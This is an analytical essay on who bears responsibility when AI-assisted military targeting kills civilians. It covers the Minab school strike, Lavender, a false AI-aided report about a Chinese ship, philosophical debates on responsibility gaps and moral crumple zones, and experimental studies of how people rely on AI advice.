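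The March and September accounts can both be right. People had left a false record in the database, and the software may have contributed by letting staff use the record so quickly and by giving them the impression that someone or something had checked it. The strike officer in the worked example made the same assumption about the reviewers. Maven included Anthropic's Claude model at the time, but New York Times reporting suggested that this attack may not have used it.

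### Minab: whether anyone committed a crime

On 14 September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, *UN report finds “reasonable grounds” for US war crimes in missile strike*, 2026). Reasonable grounds would support an arrest warrant at the ICC but not a conviction, and the quoted finding concerns a state rather than an individual. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

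The debate continued in November with a two-part analysis by Amann and Dannenbaum in Just Security. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examines the available evidence on whether the strike violated humanitarian law. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026) addresses American accountability under that law.

Two articles from March, before the reports of ignored warnings, disagree about the mental element. *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a mistake caused by old database entries falls well short of an intentional attack on civilians, since nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo thinks the failure to verify was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that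 it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended such an attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

Bo's inference is too quick for staff who never saw a recent image. The playground would have been obvious to anyone who looked, but by the reasoning of her 2021 article, staff who didn't look could not have consciously accepted the risk. The July report supports a better argument against the senior officers. If they knew that records had to be updated before use and approved the targets anyway, they may have accepted a risk of hitting civilians. That could be enough under Galić, but probably not under the Rome Statute.

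The time between missiles also matters. *When Intelligence Fails* describes three impacts and reports that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second hit. Later accounts mention two missiles. If anyone in the chain of command learned what the first missile had hit while there was still time to stop the next, the mistake would no longer be an excuse. If the missiles were already in flight with fixed targets, that knowledge would have come too late.

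According to the same article, a conviction based on command responsibility is unlikely without evidence that commanders were specifically warned of the misclassification. But the article uses the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. Under the "should have known" test for military commanders, a prosecutor could argue after the July reports that a careful commander would have asked which targets had not been updated. That would still show only that commanders had notice of errors, not of crimes. If the staff who prepared the coordinates made an honest mistake, any case against the officers who approved the targets would have to rest on their own conduct.

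The article describes dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge, since it doesn't require intent to hit a school. An ICC prosecution is very unlikely because neither Iran nor the United States has joined the Rome Statute. Iran would have to accept the court's jurisdiction, or the Security Council would have to refer the case, which the United States could veto. No prosecution is publicly known.

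Bo also writes that platforms of this kind let planners choose datasets, flag how recent the data is and require extra verification. If old data went into the system, she argues, failing to configure those settings would in itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions. On that view, a configuring officer's bad setting can be unlawful even if everyone who later relied on it acted in good faith, though it is not by itself a war crime.

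### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of further Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now recheck the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more publicly available information, which would have helped in Minab, where the school had had an online presence for years. They also follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

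Officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own, and it can't correct the authoritative databases. An analyst still has to act on a flag, and someone has to fix the record, or the school could reappear on the next list. The flags also create a new threshold. If the software marks 50 of 1,000 targets as inconsistent, people will look hardest at those 50 and may treat the other 950 as cleared. The upgrade is an improvement only if somebody measures how many wrong targets it leaves unmarked. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answer afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm.

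### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how a false report about a Chinese ship's supposed nuclear cargo circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the Iran war, and how the military began planning a response. An analyst using AI made the mistake.

No preset limit is known to have played a part. The AI's output passed through an analyst before it reached the report, which then went out as ordinary intelligence to readers who had no obvious reason to repeat the analyst's work. The error came to light when planes were already in the air, but before anyone boarded. That is better than Minab, but still late. When the report was written, someone could have compared its claim about the cargo with a source the AI had not processed.

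If the boarding had gone ahead, it could have started a fight with China. Command responsibility would still have been of little use, because the analyst made a mistake, and stopping and searching a foreign merchant ship on a false suspicion is not in itself a war crime.

### The six cases against the elements of the doctrine

In every case, someone had command over the people involved, and the lack of a machine "subordinate" never prevented a prosecution. The entries for Lavender and Minab rest on reports that no court has tested.

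| Case | AI or threshold | Effective control | Underlying crime | What superiors knew | Measure that might have prevented the harm | What followed for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Preset rules and automatic fire; no modern AI | Over the crews | None apparent | Identification had failed in exercises | Tighter missile criteria; automatic fire off | No known charges |
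| Kunduz, 2015 | Neither | Over the aircrew and ground force | Military said none, as the attack was unintentional | Headquarters had the hospital's coordinates | Checking the no-strike list | 16 disciplined, none charged |
| Kabul, 2021 | Neither | Over the strike team | Military review found none | Believed the driver was a bomber | Someone assigned to challenge the identification | No discipline |
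| Lavender | Reported AI score and movable cut-off; Israel denies predictive AI | Over the targeting staff | Possible, untested | Reportedly an error rate of about 10% | Real checks of each identity | No known punishment |
| Minab, 2026 | Maven reportedly used; target tiers, no known score | Over the targeting staff | Disputed | Reportedly that target data needed updating | Refreshing the data or holding the target | Review unpublished, no known charges |
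| Chinese ship, 2026 | AI-assisted report; no known threshold | Over the boarding force | None apparent | Believed the report | A second source before launch | No known charges |

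## Whether a responsibility gap remains when a person chose the setting

None of the six cases is known to have led to a criminal charge over the error itself, but that doesn't establish what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Such a gap exists only if nobody deserved blame, and prosecutors may have failed to charge people who did. The philosophers who introduced the idea were writing about machines that escape human control, whereas the man in the worked example died because of a number that one person entered and another approved.

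### Machines that learn

The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the particular facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do.
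3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
4. Society will keep using such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle used in the normal way burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks no manual can settle responsibility this way for a machine that rewrites its own rules.

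Matthias's closest example to a review threshold is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, in places without an experienced pathologist. The designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. He argues that the programmer isn't responsible for the false alarms if the system's limits were known beforehand, because trading missed cancers for less dangerous errors was the best anyone could do.

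The clinic had no expert who could have checked the diagnoses, but the headquarters has reviewers, and its officers decided which proposals those reviewers would see. The threshold also involves no learning, since it stays at 0.6 until someone changes it. The model that produces the risk score may be as unpredictable as Matthias supposes, so his second premise can hold for the score without holding for the threshold.

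Matthias argues in a footnote that a known error rate doesn't supply the missing foresight, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without any guarantee about the result, and a good statistic makes it clearer what risk they took. He is right, though, that an error rate contains nothing about this particular man, and his first premise requires knowledge of particular facts. On that premise, the commander's control over the setting did not extend to the death.

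### Nobody left to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers who might be to blame.

Sparrow argues that if the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. A weapon that learns may also do things its programmers neither wanted nor predicted, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commander is unfair too, because orders influence such a weapon but don't determine its choices. Blaming the machine makes sense only if people can punish it, and punishment requires a being that can suffer. He concludes that using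 these weapons wrongs either the victims, who have nobody to hold responsible, or the officer blamed for something beyond their control.

By Sparrow's own reasoning, the step about the commander fails for a review threshold. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire takes the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. Software that applies a fixed cut-off has no ends of its own, so it is like the artillery. Sparrow does see a version of the problem when a human makes the final decision but relies on an AI, as when a fighter pilot's display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The strike officer is in much the same position as that pilot, but in the strike officer's case a commander agreed to release identifications that nobody had checked.

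Sparrow allows that some accidental deaths in war are nobody's responsibility, and objects only to methods that typically produce such deaths. This part of his argument is harder to dismiss. The headquarters releases about ten wrong targets a week under the same setting. If the setting was sensible and nobody deserves blame for those errors, the method produces them regularly, and his objection applies even though no killer robot is involved.

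### Four gaps in one headquarters

Both arguments are about blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that blame is only one form of responsibility that can be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Depends on why the commander approved 0.6 |
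| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | The strike officer can't explain why nobody checked the man |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their actions to a public forum | The value and its error rate are probably secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Staff may each assume that someone else is watching the unreviewed outputs |

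A person's choice of threshold matters mainly for culpability. It does little for the public, who may never learn that there was a threshold. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar shift in government offices, where discretion has moved from officials who dealt with citizens in person to specialists who program the software and whose work is harder to scrutinise. The officer who sets the threshold is the same kind of specialist.

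A system doesn't have to learn, or even be a computer, to produce a responsibility gap. When enough people contribute to a result, each may have done too little to deserve blame for it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command, which exists partly to settle who is responsible for what. That helps when one person failed badly, but it helps less when the configuring officer, the commander, the developer and whoever decided the number of reviewers were each slightly careless, because none of them did anything as bad as killing a family.

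### Three commanders who approve 0.6

Suppose three commanders in identical headquarters approve a threshold of 0.6, and in each case an unreviewed error kills a man and his family.

The reckless commander knows from random samples that about ten wrong targets a week go through without review. Four trained reviewers are idle and could check all the unreviewed outputs, but the commander doesn't use them because their rejections would lower the weekly number of strikes. The negligent commander has the same four idle reviewers and has never asked how often the unreviewed outputs are wrong. The careful commander has asked, can't get more reviewers, and has tried a longer queue, which let more errors through.

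All three headquarters use the same setting, so an investigator can't tell from it who deserves blame. The reckless commander plainly does, even without knowing which family would die. On the usual view, the negligent commander does too. Some philosophers doubt that anyone is to blame for a risk they failed to notice, but if they are right, a surgeon who forgot to wash would be equally excused, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

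A commander who chose the threshold carefully may still be to blame, because a sensible threshold can be part of an unreasonable plan. Whoever set the weekly number of targets has to justify that number too. The family's death leaves nobody to blame only if the pace, the staffing and the threshold were all defensible. This can happen, but in far fewer cases than those in which the software made a mistake.

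### Whether this is a gap or an accident

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) says a responsibility gap exists only when nobody can justly be blamed for what an autonomous system did, and the system's autonomy is the reason. He argues that autonomy never excuses carelessness or malice. For example, an engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is to blame for injuries to bystanders, even though she couldn't predict what it would do. He challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

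The example of the careful commander doesn't answer that challenge, because the commander's excuse doesn't depend on the software's autonomy. The commander would be just as blameless if clerks had sorted the proposals by a written rule with the same error rate.

According to Königs, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer go further in a 2018 paper and deny that gaps arise at all. He reports that they define a gap as a case where it is appropriate to hold someone responsible but nobody can justly be held responsible. By that definition, the careful commander's case has no gap if nobody did anything wrong, because then there is no culprit to look for. But the family's relatives still have a reasonable complaint, because somebody chose the policy knowing it would kill people like those they lost. Königs himself doesn't rule gaps out.

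A related reply treats the threshold as a tolerance level. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute it to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. In their view, society accepts this if engineers have kept the risk as low as is technologically feasible, and has reason to accept the same from AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this restates the problem, because engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges and nobody has settled what they are for AI. The risk is also easier to justify for bridges because the people exposed to it generally get to use them, while the man in the worked example got nothing from the targeting software.

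*“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne 2025) is the most direct recent objection to Königs, who had argued that even if responsibility gaps exist, they needn't worry anyone. Champagne replies that the word "gap" already implies that something is wrong, so a gap that worries nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He adds that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does, so it is useless to ask its makers to take more care.

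The second point doesn't carry over to a threshold, because the link between the setting and the release of a proposal is short and anyone can inspect it. The first is mostly about how "responsibility gap" is defined. Königs deliberately excludes from his definition the idea that someone ought to answer, and says that if it were included, he would deny that gaps exist. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

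A better objection to the claim that gaps are harmless is that carelessness can be hard to prove. Königs reasons that people keep their incentive to be careful because careless people remain blameworthy, but this holds only if others can tell who was careless. A headquarters that took no samples and kept no record of its reasons can claim afterwards that it did its best, and nobody may be able to prove otherwise.

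### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the premise that commanders lack control. On his account, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the commander gave a certain order, and in none of them if the commander didn't.

If the commander orders the release of unreviewed proposals, at least one wrong target reaches the strike cell without review in practically every week. If the commander holds those proposals instead, this never happens, so the commander controls this outcome. The commander lacks the same control over this particular man's death, which doesn't reliably follow from the order. In a similar week, the software might have identified him correctly, or given him a score of 0.62 and sent him to a reviewer.

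Himmelreich accepts this difference. He argues that control over the risk is enough to form part of the basis for the commander's responsibility, and that this responsibility may mean having to explain oneself and perhaps apologise, without being to blame.

In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) raise an objection based on the difference between responsibility for deploying a machine that might do harm and responsibility for the harm it does. In their view, a commander is responsible for the deployment, but some responsibility for the harm belongs to nobody. They call this residual responsibility. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, whom they cite, doubt that any responsibility is missing. They argue that some seems to be left over only if one assumes that the total blame should equal what a human wrongdoer would have deserved, and that there is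 no good reason to assume this.

This reply seems right for the worked example, since a human analyst who made the same honest mistake would have deserved little or no blame. Himmelreich's account shows that the commander had some control, but it doesn't show that a careful commander is to blame, because someone can control a risk and be justified in taking it.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

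Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in earlier work that, if nobody deserves the blame for what an autonomous machine does, a person could voluntarily accept it beforehand. In the headquarters, the commander might sign a statement accepting blame for every error that scores below 0.6. Officers who have to sign such a statement will probably ask more questions about the error rate first.

This approach is weak because a signature can't make someone deserve blame. If the careful commander signs and an error follows, colleagues who condemn the commander are blaming someone who did nothing wrong, which is the unfairness that worried Sparrow. The commander's consent makes this easier to accept, but consent is doubtful when a superior can order an officer to volunteer. A criminal court also couldn't convict the commander based on the signature alone.

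Maximilian Kiener considers whether people could instead take responsibility through a speech act, such as saying "this one is on me". *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* assumes for the sake of argument that AI creates such gaps. According to Champagne, Kiener holds that people can take responsibility after the harm has happened. An officer would then not have to accept responsibility in advance for unknown harms, but could decline it once the consequences of accepting were known. Officials also take responsibility in public quite often without facing any consequences.

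*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more practical version, an "advance control directive" modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. It would be a contract, made before deployment, about what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast or too slowly for human attention. The people who sign it would first work with the system in simulations, slowed down so that they can think through each decision. A commander preparing to approve a setting of 0.6 might work through a simulated week and review the proposals it would release, including the ten wrong ones. The commander would learn more about the risk this way than from the 1.25% figure.

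Devitt concedes that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this approach to work. That concession matters less for a fixed threshold than for a swarm of drones. A bigger problem with the medical comparison is that patients who sign a care directive are deciding about their own bodies, while the commander is deciding about strangers who have no say in the risk they bear. The directive can still establish who must answer for that risk.

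### Relief from blame

John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and making them is a heavy burden. Handing such a choice to a machine can relieve people of part of that burden, if society accepts that nobody will be to blame for the result. A commander with too few reviewers arguably faces a choice like this, between delaying strikes on real fighters and letting some errors through.

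Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that this relief from responsibility is the main danger. He writes that layers of computation, confidence scores and procedure can act as "moral insulation" between leaders and the force they use, so that a killing feels technically authorised and not like something they did. A review threshold could have this effect. A person might set it at 0.6, and a few weeks later staff might describe a proposal as "low risk", as though the software had discovered that nobody needed to check it.

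Filler argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. As machines get faster, he thinks, responsibility moves to the people who set the parameters beforehand. In his view, a commander who authorises a system within defined limits delegates the execution but keeps all of the responsibility. He compares this with a navy captain who loses her command over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep.

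Filler is right to look to the commander for responsibility in the worked example, but the case of the captain supports less than he wants. A navy can remove a captain to maintain standards without establishing that she personally deserves blame for the collision. Filler also accepts that commanders sometimes have no morally clean option and carry a "moral remainder" even when they chose correctly. If so, the careful commander should feel the weight of the family's death without being guilty of it. The relief Danaher describes is therefore not worth having here, because the commander, not the software, made the tragic choice by approving the value. A commander who feels relieved of that choice has less reason to reconsider the value next week.

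### Experiments on commanders

Psychologists have tested whether people who give orders feel responsible for the results. Oimann and Salatino use these experiments to assess whether command responsibility can remedy responsibility gaps, and conclude that it is sound in theory but has problems in practice.

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented Sparrow's story of the bombed soldiers to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. The German and American participants held a commander more responsible for sending an autonomous weapon than for sending a human pilot, while the Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases. In an experiment that Emilie Caspar and colleagues published in 2021, participants who gave orders rated their own responsibility higher when they commanded a robot than when they commanded a person. Neither result suggests that people excuse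 a commander because a machine carried out the order.

The same research groups also produced the troubling evidence. In a 2018 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim, and the commander told the agent to give the victim painful shocks. The researchers measured the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions, by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when they have acted voluntarily. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose for themselves, and commanders had a weaker one when they gave orders than when they delivered the shock themselves. In the 2021 study, brain areas linked to empathy were less active in people who freely chose which order to give than in people who freely chose and then acted.

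Kneer and Christen's participants also held the commander of the autonomous weapon less responsible than a human pilot who did the same thing. Oimann and Salatino take this as a sign that some responsibility disappears when a machine replaces the pilot.

They don't conclude that this makes commanders less responsible. How people feel, or whom they are inclined to blame, doesn't settle who deserves blame, and armies hold commanders responsible for human subordinates despite the same weakened sense of agency. Their practical concern is that superiors may delegate more to machines if doing so helps them escape punishment, and that a rule that ignores how people behave may not work.

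That is a sensible conclusion, though the experiments differ from setting a review threshold. The volunteers ordered one shock at a time and knew who would receive it. A commander who approves a threshold of 0.6 doesn't order any particular harm and may never hear of the victims, so the sense of agency is probably weaker still, but nobody appears to have tested this. Oimann and Salatino also cite people's readiness to treat robots as comrades as a reason to extend the doctrine to machines. This is their least convincing argument, and the worked example doesn't depend on it, because the commander has human subordinates.

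### Two commanders with different luck

Suppose two careful commanders approve a threshold of 0.6 on the same evidence. In one headquarters, a wrong proposal leads to a strike that kills the man and his family. In the other, bad weather grounds the aircraft, and somebody discovers the mistake the next morning. Most people would judge the two commanders differently, although they made the same decision for the same reasons. Philosophers call this moral luck, the apparent dependence of blame on things that nobody controlled.

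In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver is still answerable, which is different from being blameworthy. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required. The driver owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. He can be blamed for shrugging off the death as bad luck.

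David Shoemaker, whose view Kiener opposes, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. On his view, the driver has nothing to answer for, because he made no judgment that he still stands by or ought to revise. This objection is much weaker when applied to the commander, who judged that about ten unseen errors a week were acceptable. The death reflected that judgment, which the commander can either defend or change. The unlucky commander is therefore answerable to the man's relatives on both Shoemaker's view and Kiener's.

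When Kiener applies his account to AI, he finds too many responsible people instead of too few. In the worked example, the developer, the configuring officer, the commander and the strike officer could all owe the relatives an answer. But each may refer the relatives to the next, which they may find almost as frustrating as having nobody to ask.

Neither commander deserves blame if both were careful. If both had been reckless, they would deserve equal blame, even though one commander's aircraft stayed on the ground, because neither controlled the weather. Their obligations differ in that only the unlucky commander has to face the victims' relatives, but both have the same reason to re-examine the setting.

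Luck also matters less for a threshold than for a lorry driver, because the software handles so many cases. A commander who releases eight unreviewed outputs has about a 10% chance of letting an error through, so two commanders who do this can easily have different results. At 800 a week, each would release about 520 wrong targets in a year, and chance alone would rarely move that total by more than 45. An investigator can therefore learn almost nothing from a single death about whether the setting was reasonable. A large difference between two headquarters over a year, however, is a good reason to ask what one of them was doing differently.

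## How much responsibility the human reviewer carries

A comparison over a year may expose a bad setting, but an investigation usually starts with one strike and the last person who approved the target. For the eight wrong outputs that got through review in the illustrative week, that person is a reviewer. The blame the reviewer deserves depends on how good a chance they really had of stopping the strike.

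### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators' instruments didn't directly show the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident.

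Another example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. According to Devitt (2022), Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the year before. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking down shortly before the impact and could probably have prevented it by watching the road. It is harder to justify holding none of the people who removed the second crew member and turned off the automatic braking criminally responsible.

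*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in medicine, where a nurse takes the blame for not catching a chatbot's dangerous prescription. Devitt's military example, the Kunduz hospital attack, fits less well because a general was among those punished.

### Eight errors with a name beside them

A review threshold can create a moral crumple zone even if nobody intends it to. For each of the eight errors that reviewers approved, the log shows the reviewer's name and the time of approval. An investigator who already knows that the target was a civilian can look at the same intelligence and find the detail the reviewer missed. The same reviewers caught 32 other errors that week. Without the reviewers, all 50 errors would have reached the strike cell, and none would have had a reviewer's name attached.

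For the ten unseen errors, including the one about the man in the worked example, the log contains only a score and a release time. Elish gives a similar counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain, and the manufacturer was blamed. The reviewers likewise had no way of knowing about the ten errors. The strike officer was the person closest to the errors but saw an ordinary proposal. The configuring officer had made the relevant decision earlier, for hundreds of outputs at once. Blame may therefore fall on the strike officer or on nobody.

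Widening the queue to 500 outputs with the same staff would let more errors through in total. Reviewers would have signed off on all but two of them, so the fault would appear to lie almost entirely with the reviewers rather than the threshold.

### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, test a way to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine's help. The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a foregone conclusion has none. The formula is

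Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's classification. H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the person's choice without knowing the classification, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows it. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the classification, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if the classification completely determines the person's choice, and 1 if the two are independent.

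Suppose software marks 50 of 100 targets "strike" and the other 50 "hold". A reviewer agrees with 45 marks of each kind and overrules the other ten. The reviewer ends up approving 50 targets and holding 50, so H(X) is one bit. Anyone who knows the mark can predict the reviewer's choice with 90% confidence, which leaves

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The reviewer's share is 47%, although the reviewer overruled the software only one time in ten. A reviewer who always agreed would score zero.

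In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, while a red or green square showed how a classification system had rated the item. Forty percent of the items were defective. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student did 100 trials with a weaker system, which was right about 69% of the time, and 100 with a stronger one, which was right about 87% of the time. The researchers varied how much the rectangle lengths for good and defective items overlapped, so that half of the students had the same ability as the weaker system and half had the same ability as the stronger one.

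| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The predictions assume that people use the system as well as possible, but the weaker students with the stronger system fell far short of that. They overrated their own ability and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square, so a larger human share is not always safer.

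The second experiment is closer to the configuring officer's decision. Thirty students with the weaker ability used two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones but had different thresholds. One threshold suited the students' own incentives. The other was set to miss almost no defects, so the system flagged 80% of items, and only about half of those were defective. With that system, the students' measured share rose from 43% to 85%. Whoever sets a system's threshold can change how much its user contributes without changing the user or the underlying model.

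### Duty and fault

Douer and Meyer point out that their measure is an average over many decisions and can't be used to determine who was responsible for a single past event. In the illustrative week, for example, the human share is about 62% if Y is whether the software sent an output to review or released it, and X is whether the output was finally rejected or passed. All of that share comes from the 200 outputs sent to review. The reviewers' share was zero for each of the other 800, including the proposal to strike the man.

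The formula also doesn't measure how well people do their job. A reviewer who ignored the software and tossed a coin over every target would score 100%. If the software happens to be right every time, a reviewer who checks each target against an independent source and agrees scores zero, as does one who clicks through without reading, although only the first did the job. Douer and Meyer distinguish this causal responsibility from role responsibility, which concerns the duties someone has accepted, and fault depends on those duties.

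The measure is more useful before anything goes wrong. If it predicts a human share of 12%, a headquarters shouldn't rely heavily on the reviewer as a safeguard, and will have little excuse later for putting most of the blame on the reviewer.

### Whether overseers feel responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge their own responsibility when software narrows their options. The final sample was 274 people recruited online, who watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into difficulties. For each video, they had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. An AI left all six actions selectable for one group and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

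People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also made faster and more accurate decisions. Its members felt less responsible themselves, but they didn't hold the developer any more responsible than the other groups did. Across the four groups combined, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call an option like that a pseudo-choice.

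A reviewer who can approve or reject resembles the two-action group, so this evidence suggests the reviewer would feel responsible for an error. But the participants were online volunteers, and no real drone was at stake. They also reported only how responsible they felt, and a reviewer may feel guilty about an error that nobody could have caught or feel nothing about one that any careful person would have noticed.

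### Over-reliance under time pressure

The best military evidence so far is fairly encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, where they could check the advice, an estimated 8.3% of cadets followed the AI when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% of 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. These figures adjust for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing. The way a headquarters describes the software to its reviewers therefore probably affects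 how readily they follow it.

The cadets in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which gave them an advantage over the reviewer in the worked example, who sees the software's proposal first. Kahn and colleagues also couldn't test errors of omission, the kind a review threshold produces, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in two experiments made simulated decisions about whether to kill, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Their accuracy fell by about 20%, though they were less willing to abandon a judgment that someone was a civilian than one that someone was an enemy.

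*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind that a review threshold would send to a person. The model got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but brought no significant gain when it was wrong. Seeing the model's output led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. If military reviewers behave the same way, they help least when the model is wrong, which is when the headquarters most needs them.

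Over-reliance isn't inevitable, however. People in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, caught most of the AI's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine used online workers with little reason to care. Trained reviewers may therefore do better than the participants in most experiments, if they have time to use their training.

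### Whether approving in seconds is a fault

The cadets needed only seconds because they were comparing the shape of a wing with a guide. Nobody can establish in seconds that a man at a given address is a fighter. Checks of Lavender's outputs reportedly took 20 seconds each, though Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably wrong. At that speed, a headquarters could have a human review all 1,000 weekly outputs in under six hours. Every output would then count as reviewed, and every error would have a named reviewer.

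The case against the reviewer is that approving a target assures other people that it has been properly checked. The strike officer relies on that assurance, and a reviewer who clicks "approve" after a glance knows the check was less thorough than the officer assumes. The reviewer could have rejected the proposal instead. On this view, the reviewer is at fault for giving a false assurance, even if the target turns out to be correct.

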